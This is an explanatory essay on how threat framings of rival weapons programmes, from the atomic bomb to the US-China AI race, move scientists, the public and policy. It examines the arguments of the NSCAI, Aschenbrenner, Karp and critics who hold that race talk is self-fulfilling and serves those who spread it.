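# How fear of rival weapons programmes moves scientists and the public, from the atomic bomb to military AI

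## What a threat framing is, and how rival AI programmes came to be described as threats

Governments, companies and newspapers often describe a foreign weapons programme as a danger and say that their own country must match it. In 1939 refugee physicists warned President Roosevelt, in a letter that Albert Einstein signed, that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In the late 1950s American politicians spoke of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Since the mid-2010s officials and executives have described artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms, usually as a race between the United States and China.

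A threat framing presents a foreign programme as a danger in order to call for a particular response. People disagree about whether threat framings bring scientists into weapons work and keep them there, change what the public will support, or mostly provide a public justification for decisions that officials had already made for other reasons. Military AI is AI that armed forces use for anything from logistics to weapons that select targets without a human decision. People also disagree about whether describing a rival's military AI programme as a threat would help or harm research on making the technology safe.

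### One sentence written four ways

Suppose that an intelligence service holds two satellite photographs and a procurement notice about a neighbour's drones. (The case is invented.) An official could turn that evidence into any of these sentences:

- A plain estimate: "They will probably have about 200 autonomous drones by 2029; our confidence is moderate."
- A threat framing: "They will probably have about 200 autonomous drones by 2029, enough to close our airfields, so parliament should pay for air defences this year."
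- Threat inflation: "They will have thousands of autonomous drones within months, and parliament should pay for air defences this year."
- Securitisation: "Their drones put the nation's survival at stake, and we cannot let the usual rules on budgets, exports and publication slow us down."

A threat framing adds a danger and a request to the estimate, and may be entirely true. Threat inflation presents the danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence available at the time supports. An official who exaggerates has therefore inflated the threat even if the claim turns out to be right by luck. Reporting thin evidence fairly is not inflation, even if the report turns out to be wrong.

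Securitisation, a term from international relations, means taking a question out of ordinary politics by presenting it as a matter of national survival. The term concerns which rules apply to the question, so a speaker can securitise even a real threat. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* applies the term to AI companies and investors who call foreign AI development an existential threat to the West and its values.

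Real statements often combine threat framing with threat inflation. In late 2026 President Trump urged Congress to approve $1.5 trillion in military spending and wrote that "China is spending over 4 Trillion Dollars, including Subsidies, on their Military". This is a threat framing because it pairs the figure with a request. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* compares that figure with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of $336 billion for 2025, which is about one-twelfth as large. Unless the subsidies can account for the difference, the statement also inflates the threat.

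The same article includes a gap claim, a statement that one's own country is behind a rival in something that can be counted. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimated that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute had written in 2022 that threat inflation is "a major problem" in judging China's forces. According to Hindustan Times' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year*, the consultancy's founder, Jackie Deal, rejected that criticism of her study because the study estimated what comparable systems would cost the United States to buy. Whether such a figure is inflated can depend on the method used, which few readers see.

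### How a framing could act on scientists and on the public

A threat framing could move a scientist by conviction, if she hears that the rival is ahead and concludes that she has a duty to do the work. It could also move her without changing her mind, if it persuades legislators to fund a laboratory that then offers her a grant. It could affect her career too, because a national priority brings promotions, security clearances and interesting posts, and employers change what their staff work on. In February 2025, for instance, Google amended its guidelines to permit military weapons and surveillance uses of its AI while some employees were still protesting, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. Finally, a state can use compulsion by conscripting people, classifying their results or forbidding them to work for foreigners.

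These routes predict different behaviour later. A scientist who joined out of conviction has a reason to leave once the rival's programme proves small or collapses, but one who joined for the grant has no such reason while the grants last. In practice the motives mix, and people's later accounts tend to favour conviction.

A threat framing could make the public perceive more danger, change how much they trust the general or minister who is speaking, and increase their support for military spending. One of these effects can occur without the others. Someone may believe what they are told about a Chinese drone programme and still prefer a treaty to a larger budget, while someone who distrusts the speaker may dismiss the danger. Survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give respondents different texts and compare their answers, can measure each effect separately. An ordinary poll can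 show only that people who are afraid also tend to support spending.

### What "strengthen" and "distort" mean for safety research

Safety research is work to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control involving a dangerous technology. It includes developing ways to test the technology and to verify agreements about it. A threat framing strengthens this research if important hazards become better understood, or easier to test for, than they would otherwise have been. It distorts the research if it changes what people study, who may study it or what they may publish, so that important hazards end up less well understood than they could have been with the same effort.

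Strengthening and distortion involve different comparisons, so one programme can do both. Suppose fear of a rival doubles the number of people who test AI models, but all the newcomers test for help with cyberattacks and none may publish. Knowledge of the cyber hazard grows, which is strengthening. The world might have learned a good deal more if the same newcomers had covered more hazards and been free to publish, and that shortfall is distortion. In a worse case, the programme also hires away the people who were studying loss of control, and that hazard becomes less well understood than before. A larger safety budget is therefore not enough to judge the effect of the fear. It also matters which topics the budget pays for, what the nationality and clearance rules are, and what gets published.

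### From the 2015 letter to the Shenzhen summit

The phrase "AI arms race" spread as a warning against having one. In 2015 prominent AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter on autonomous weapons that described the choice as "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". By 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, was using the phrase for the opposite purpose. He wanted more American investment in AI and said of the arms race that "we're not yet in it". Both quotations come from *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

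Between those two dates, China published a plan that became standard evidence for the race narrative, the account of AI as a contest between states that one side will win. The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, published in July 2017, set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In the United States, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, issued its final report in response in March 2021. The commission warned that the United States was unprepared for the competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment among the commission's recommendations.

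In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer, citing a report in WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at the White House science office and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. From then on, officials had the job of enforcing regulations tied to the race narrative.

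AI Now says that until about 2023, industry mostly invoked the race to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law and the antitrust bills of 2022. After that, it says, the race was also used to justify subsidies, direct investment and export controls. The companies changed their own positions too. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta offered its Llama models to the US government for national security work that November.

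In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time. The investor Marc Andreessen called the release "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. He had just signed an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which argued that the United States should win the AI race.

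China and the United States then turned to talks. On 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text, printed beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

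The United States and China then held talks while continuing to compete. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and added that neither should have illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American laboratories' lead was the best defence against them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should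 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Trump's own summary was that "whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous*.

It is unclear how far the military understanding can be relied on. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included it, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Bessent also described its scope in two ways, speaking first of human involvement in "any" military decision and then of a bar on autonomy for "major" military actions, which he did not define. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says more broadly and vaguely that the two countries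 should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control.

### How China describes American military AI

Chinese officials mostly used cooperative language that autumn and directed their objections at the chip rules. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in the week of the summit. Commentators were blunter. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that Washington was "weaponising and militarising AI". *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that he said China would never let any country achieve dominance in AI and offered Chinese open-source AI as part of the answer. Like the American speeches, his described a danger abroad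 and presented a programme at home as the response.

Chinese military researchers worry that American AI, by combining data from satellites, radars and other sensors, could find and track China's missiles well enough for the United States to destroy them in a first strike. China's nuclear strategy depends on enough warheads surviving such a strike to retaliate. The researchers also expect the time for a decision in a nuclear crisis to shrink from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, which would push Beijing to choose between launching on warning and risking its whole arsenal. These findings come from a New York Times review of more than a hundred recent Chinese studies, as reported by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*.

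Jacob Stokes of CNAS told the Times that America's lead in advanced chips makes the worry worse. The export controls exist to protect that lead, so a measure Washington presents as a response to a Chinese threat also raises Chinese estimates of the threat from America. Some of the Chinese researchers are wary of their own country's haste. One study from two military institutes warned that AI in command systems could amplify false data in a crisis and lead commanders into disastrous decisions.

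### How often the press framed AI as a contest

Two CSET studies tried to count how often the race narrative appeared in print. CSET alumni helped shape the chip controls, so the centre is not a detached observer, but its researchers criticised the arms-race language.

The earlier study, CSET's *Mainframes* (2020), searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for a "competition frame", defined as any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies. It also classified each use by whether its purpose was to motivate a change, explain the state of the world, or criticise the frame itself. Most uses were explanatory. Only the motivating ones come near a threat framing in the sense above. In the United States, the people most often associated with those came from the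 technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) used a much wider sample of 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. A program flagged the competition frame wherever AI appeared within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "rivalry" or "battle", and used other word lists to find three more frames.

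| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic Gold Rush (AI brings great wealth) | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World Without Work (AI replaces human labour) | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer Robots (weapons act without supervision) | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four framings and made up about half of all the uses the researchers found in 2020, but it appeared in only about 1.4% of AI articles over the whole period. The true share is probably higher, because when the researchers read a sample of 250 articles to check the search, they found six that it should have caught. Six articles are too few to generalize from confidently, but if the same rate held across all the unflagged articles, the search missed nearly as many framed articles as it found.

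Other features of the data have the opposite effect for anyone interested in rival states. The frame includes rivalry between companies, and its largest single source was PR Newswire, a press-release distributor, with 380 of the 1,702 uses. The database did not include The Wall Street Journal or The Washington Post.

In both studies, the competition frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China published its plan. The plan therefore cannot have started the talk of a race, though it may have helped sustain it. The data in both studies also end before the commission's final report, the chip controls and DeepSeek, so they don't cover the years when the narrative gained most of its influence on policy.

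## The view that a real rival justifies recruiting scientists

Many of the people who call for an American response to foreign AI programmes believe that the danger is real. If they are right, describing it to scientists is no more manipulative than warning a town about a flood. Their case has five premises:

1. AI is militarily decisive, or close to it.
2. A hostile state is pursuing it.
3. Researchers in companies and universities will not do enough defence work unless someone asks them to.
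4. Telling them and the public about the danger is therefore honest and necessary.
5. A country with a secure lead can afford to be more careful than a country in a close race.

Someone who accepts only the first four claims already has a reason to recruit scientists. The claim about caution matters most to people who also fear AI itself, because it lets them support a faster programme for the sake of safety.

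### Who relies on which premise

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which reported to Congress in 2021, based its argument mainly on China's strength and the shortage of skilled people. The commissioners wrote in their *Final Report* that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They also argued that people could not react fast enough to stop cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles guided by AI, so a country without its own military AI could not defend itself. The chair, Eric Schmidt, and vice chair, Robert Work, called the lack of skilled staff the "human deficit" and, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, described it as the greatest single obstacle to using AI for national security.

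The commission's remedies were mostly money, training and visas. It recommended:

- an academy to train government technologists, a civilian reserve, and a digital corps modelled on the Army Medical Corps;
- a second National Defense Education Act, with thousands of fellowships for students;
- $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026;
- enough investment in chip-making to stay two generations ahead of China.

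NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* also recommends that Congress double the number of employment-based green cards and give one to every vetted foreigner who earns an American doctorate in science or engineering and has a job offer in the field. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which they considered neither feasible nor in America's interest. But they wanted Washington to affirm publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

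In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, could do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead technologically. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and could even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched.

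He also gives the fullest version of the argument that a lead improves safety. With a lead of two months, he writes, the United States would have to race on whatever the risks. With two years, it could use some of the lead to, for instance, stop for six months and check that its systems were under control. He considers an early treaty "fanciful", because if a few months' lead is decisive, each side has a strong incentive to cheat. He would instead wait until China could see that it was going to lose, then offer to share the benefits and leave its government alone in return for limits on its AI.

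In another chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of this work by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would be constantly monitored and less free to leave. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also tells his fellow researchers that "it will be our duty to serve the free world".

Alex Karp relies most on the premise about reluctant researchers. He runs Palantir, which sells software to American and allied armed forces for selecting targets, among other uses. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) complained that many Silicon Valley engineers would write software to place advertisements but not software for the Marines. He wrote that adversaries would not pause for "theatrical debates" about military technology. In February 2025, Karp and Zamiska, his colleague at Palantir, called for a new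 Manhattan Project to build military AI and argued that the people most able to build it were also the most ambivalent about working with the military.

Palantir repeated the argument in April 2026 in a list of 22 points, which had 32 million views on X, according to Fortune (2026). In *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Karp and Zamiska assert that the engineering elite has an "affirmative obligation" to take part in national defence. They also propose that the country consider replacing its all-volunteer force with universal service, which would compel people to serve rather than appeal to their conscience.

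Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a coalition of democracies to hold the lead in AI. The essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he says the coalition's bargaining power would come from "robust military superiority" and from offering to share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. After DeepSeek released R1, he also defended export controls as a way to keep democracies ahead.

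The Trump administration describes the prize more broadly. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the plan, as Asia Times quotes it, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, so America must win this race as it won the space race. The NSCAI had explicitly rejected that comparison four years earlier. The race to the Moon ended when astronauts landed there, but a race to build the largest AI ecosystem has no obvious equivalent endpoint.

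| Holder | What AI gives the leader | What the lead is for |
|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | An advantage in many civilian and military fields | Security, prosperity and democratic norms |
| Aschenbrenner | The power to disarm even a nuclear state | Time for safety work, then a deal with the losers |
| Karp | The deterrent that succeeds the atomic bomb | Deterrence and bargaining power |
| Amodei | Military superiority | Bargaining power for a democratic coalition |
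| AI Action Plan | Control of standards, with economic and military benefits | Dominance |

On this evidence, Aschenbrenner is the only one of the five who treats gaining time for safety as a central purpose of the lead. The NSCAI also wanted safety work, but for nearly the opposite reason, because it would help to win the competition. It recommended more testing and more research on reliability because commanders would not use, and Congress would not fund, systems they could not trust. Karp also wants barriers that stop AI from connecting itself to power grids or defence networks, but he does not make them depend on a lead.

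### The Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), that applied the race narrative to government science. In it he describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The order directed the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, to build a shared research platform that combines its supercomputers, cloud computing and the government's scientific data. Researchers will use the platform to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, from fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum science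 and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American research.

The order recruits people through fellowships, internships and apprenticeships, and brings in companies through research agreements. It requires strict vetting of the platform's users, but nobody has to move to a secret site. AI safety is not among the six fields it names, although the secretary may add others.

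*How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, from the research institute Epoch AI, suggests that such a project would have three features: the government would start it, it would pool the computing power of private companies, and its spending on computing would reach a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peak. Genesis clearly has the first feature. It invites companies to cooperate but does not pool their computing power, and the order sets no budget and makes much of the work "subject to available appropriations". *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that administration officials nonetheless compared its scale with that of both earlier programmes. The order itself claims only similar urgency and ambition.

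The order also differs from the appeal that Einstein signed in 1939 because it names no rival country and describes no foreign programme, so a reader can't check whether it exaggerates what a rival has built. It tells officials to look for opportunities to collaborate with scientists abroad.

### What "decisive" means for a general-purpose technology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 as one large enough to allow complete world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing seldom use his term and speak instead of superiority, leadership or dominance, which require very different amounts of power. For example, better logistics planning gives an army an advantage but does not enable it to disarm a nuclear state.

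The NSCAI commissioners' own report gives good reason to doubt that AI is decisive in Bostrom's sense. They wrote that AI is "not a single technology breakthrough", so there may be no date on which one side has AI and the other does not. Much of the report is about slow procurement, poor data systems and untrained staff. If those are the obstacles, a country can have the best models and still have a mediocre military.

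The Gulf War comparison has a similar weakness. The coalition won with weapons it had already built and crews it had already trained, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A country with a lead in AI research would still have to design, test and manufacture weapons and train people to use them before it had that kind of superiority.

Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would speed up those steps too. Automated researchers would solve robotics, robots would build the factories, and the first superintelligent systems might disable older forces by hacking alone. He uses "decisive" to mean able to destroy a rival's military power without heavy losses. Whether AI could provide this ability depends on how quickly research would turn into working weapons, and he admits nobody knows "the limits of science and the many frictions that could slow things down".

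The weaker claim that AI is useful for cyber defence, intelligence and targeting is much easier to support. It justifies hiring engineers for those jobs, just as armed forces hire people to work on radar, but not treating every month of delay as a threat to national survival or giving up on a treaty. Those conclusions depend on Aschenbrenner's stronger claim, so evidence for the weaker one is not enough to support them.

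### What the holders know about the rival

In 2024, Aschenbrenner based his argument about China on its capabilities. He noted that Huawei's AI chips were only about two to three times worse for their price than Nvidia's, and that China had built roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. He expected Western laboratories to keep better algorithms than China unless it stole them, and he thought the laboratories' poor security made theft easy.

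He is more careful about what China intends. He describes what will happen "if and when" the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", says he does not know its intentions, and recommends assuming it will make an all-out effort. That is a reasonable assumption for a defence planner, because preparations take years. But a recruiter who presented it as the fact that "China is racing to build superintelligence" would be exaggerating the threat.

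Karp makes fewer claims that can be checked. Neither his 2023 article nor the 22 points describes a particular foreign AI programme. The NSCAI made more specific claims about China, which can be checked against the historical record.

Critics also argue that such warnings can help to produce the rival effort they describe. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that *Situational Awareness*, by presenting AI as a matter of national survival, makes the dangerous world it predicts more likely. Karp holds that adversaries will build military AI whatever Americans do. The two positions imply different predictions of what Chinese leaders would do if the United States slowed down, and Karp asserts his without supporting it.

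### Whether researchers need persuading

The evidence that skilled people are scarce is better than the evidence that fear would end the shortage. NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* describes an "alarming talent deficit" in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It also counts 433,116 open computer science jobs in the United States in 2019, against 71,226 new graduates. Those figures cover the whole economy, so they show that the government had to compete for staff, but they are little evidence of whether those staff objected to military work.

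The remedies in the NSCAI's plan also suggest that it is mainly Congress that has to be alarmed, so that it will pay for the scholarships and change the visa rules. Some of the plan's other proposals work against recruitment, because they would tighten visa vetting to protect American research from foreign governments.

Karp can point to employees who refused military work. More than 3,000 Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse surveillance images, and the company withdrew. But Karp and Zamiska report that the Pentagon requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2% of its proposed budget. A department that spends so little on AI will employ few AI researchers, however willing they are. A defender of Karp's view could reply that the number of willing people matters less than their ability, and that a few refusals by leading engineers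 can stop an important project.

The shortage alone does not create a duty to warn people. The NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* included the principle that private-sector leaders and officials must build a shared sense of responsibility for security, and a government may fairly ask citizens for help. Aschenbrenner adds that early warnings are easy to ignore. After the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research on chain reactions, and the physicist Leo Szilard believed that official slowness had delayed the work by at least a year.

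To give such a warning honestly, a person must also pass on the doubts and disclose any interest. Karp disclosed his, telling readers that Palantir had "a stake in this debate". Two NSCAI members, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. An interest is a reason to ask for evidence that someone without that interest could check, but it does not make a warning false.

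Claims of urgency are harder to check. The NSCAI wrote in 2021 that the United States "must act now". A commission convened by the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, used almost the same words five years later and warned that the window for change was narrowing. Both may have been right, since a country can face a series of real deadlines. But a scientist deciding whether to leave other work needs to know what will happen by when, and what evidence would show that the emergency had passed.

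### Whether a country would spend its lead on caution

Aschenbrenner himself makes much of the case against his hope. In *The Project*, he writes that AI laboratories have ordinary commercial incentives and that competition could push all of them to race through the most dangerous period. A lead over China does not remove that pressure. If American companies were two years ahead of China but only weeks ahead of one another, a company that stopped for six months would lose its place to another American company, so the companies would have to agree to stop together.

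This is one reason he wants a government project, which could make the decision for all of them. Yet he is "not confident that a government project would be competent" to make it. He imagines officials considering a three-month delay after ambiguous safety tests, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen their model. They would no longer know whether they were far enough ahead to delay. Staff who joined because they were told the rival was close behind might also find it hard to believe there was time to stop.

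The reply is that a lead only has to make caution possible. A country that is ahead can choose to pause, while one that is level with its rival may be unable to, even if its leaders want to. Game theorists have modelled this trade-off. A lead does offer that choice, but how a country uses it depends on what its leaders want. A leader who seeks "unchallenged" dominance, as Trump does in the Action Plan, has a reason to use each gain to extend the lead. Recruits who joined to buy time for safety could find that they had helped to extend the lead instead.

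Aschenbrenner's historical example is the American effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by offering other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint. He calls it the only path "that's been shown to work". But the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years before President Eisenhower made that offer in his Atoms for Peace speech. Five countries had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the Soviet Union had helped negotiate the treaty. American strength may have helped, since the United States still had a much larger arsenal than the Soviet Union in 1953. However, the United States did not have to defeat the Soviet Union first, and the treaty depended on Soviet cooperation.

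## The view that the framing creates the race and serves those who spread it

Critics of the race narrative make two separate arguments against people who want the United States to race China. The first is that announcing a race helps to produce the rival effort it warns about. Those who favour racing usually take China's programme as given and ask only how to respond to it. The second is that companies and agencies promote the claim that there is a race because they gain from it. Either argument could be right without the other, since a sincere official could provoke a rival, and a company could lobby with a false claim that nobody in Beijing hears.

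The distinction between a race and talk of a race goes back at least to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. They treated the narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risks such as cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They wrote that the narrative also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

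### How announcing a race could start one

Grace Werner described the feedback loop in Palladium in August 2024. The more the West presents AI as a contest with one winner, she wrote, the more China feels compelled to speed up, which in turn makes Western governments feel more justified in speeding up too. This loop depends on several conditions.

For the framing to create a race, Chinese leaders have to hear the announcement of one and take it as a statement of intent. American executives and officials mostly address legislators, regulators and the Pentagon, and a foreign government might discount what they say as a bid for money. But some statements are hard to discount. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think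 tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan's talk of global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is the kind of reaction one would expect if the argument is right.

The United States has been less consistent in its actions than in its statements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A Chinese official who watched Washington's actions as well as its statements would get a mixed signal. The same paper notes that nobody can count AI the way they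 count planes or missiles, so two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead. This makes it easy for each to assume the worst.

For the framing to create the race, China must then speed up because of what it heard, and this is the hardest step to establish. Werner lists Chinese export restrictions on gallium and germanium, which chip-makers need, new tax incentives, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund announced in May 2024. She presents these as retaliation for American trade and technology restrictions, which would have hurt Chinese companies even if no American had used the word "race". The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade, so China was already subsidising chips. A critic who blames the framing has to show that Washington would not have imposed the chip controls without it. That is plausible, since several of the officials involved believed that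 the first country to reach AGI might keep its lead for good, but it adds another step to the argument.

China could also respond to talk of a race by trying to stop everyone else. Werner thinks its leaders might do this, by disrupting the production of advanced chips or moving against Taiwan, if they accepted that AI was decisive but concluded that they could not catch up. That would be worse than a race, so talk of a race could be dangerous even if China did not join one.

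This view requires American officials to treat the Chinese response as independent proof that they were right. A good example came after DeepSeek released R1, when David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the model showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI. He used a Chinese success to justify lighter American rules. It is much less clear that American talk had anything to do with R1, since DeepSeek's chief executive has AGI ambitions of his own.

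Lastly, the responses have to be large enough to keep the loop going. Suppose, using invented numbers, that talk of a race leads the United States to spend an extra $100 billion, and that each side then matches half of the other's latest increase. China adds $50 billion, the United States adds $25 billion, China adds $12.5 billion, and the increases soon die away. In total, the United States spends about $133 billion extra and China about $67 billion. If each side instead matches every increase in full, spending keeps rising. The same mechanism can therefore produce a somewhat larger competition or a runaway one, depending on how strongly each government reacts, which outsiders can't easily measure.

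### Whether a race can be both a fiction and self-fulfilling

Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, circulated as a draft in 2025 and published in 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In an article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he calls the narrative powerful but misleading.

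His claim is narrower than his title suggests. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote a passage in which he calls it "plausible" that the leading country could at some point make its advantage permanent. The fiction, in his view, is that China is already trying to do this first.

Critics who call the race a fiction and also say that fear of it is self-fulfilling face a difficulty. According to Transformer, American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017. If China still isn't racing to superintelligence after years of such talk, the talk has not been self-fulfilling so far. If China has started racing because of it, the race is no longer a fiction. Critics can avoid this problem by presenting self-fulfilment as a forecast, as Rendall and colleagues do when they say that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes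 hold. That is a reasonable worry, but evidence of Chinese restraint then supports calling the narrative inflated and does little to show that it could provoke a race.

Other writers put more weight on choices that the framing rules out early. In an anthology that the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge announced in June, contributors warn that a framing, accurate or not, can fulfil itself by narrowing what politicians think they can do. One contributor, Verity Harding, formerly the first global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, calls the zero-sum arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism", according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

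### What companies and agencies gain

*When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the study behind the Transformer article. It traces how technology companies have used the race narrative to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks told Transformer that the incentive was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

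Contracts are the clearest gain for those who spread the framing. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that sells data and software for AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive gives similar warnings, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon arguably gained as well, since its budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024.

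These figures show a motive but not an effect. Palantir might have won its contracts on the quality of its software, and the Pentagon might have asked for more AI money because AI had become more useful. Sincere people can also profit from what they believe. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. Both an opportunist and someone who believed his own forecast would do that.

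Rendall and colleagues add that self-interested claims can survive scrutiny because the people making them have information that outsiders lack. They compare the AI industry to groups in earlier periods that had this advantage and a stake in competitive policies, and that exaggerated foreign threats. For example, a senator who wants to know how close a Chinese model is to an American one will probably ask the companies that build the American models.

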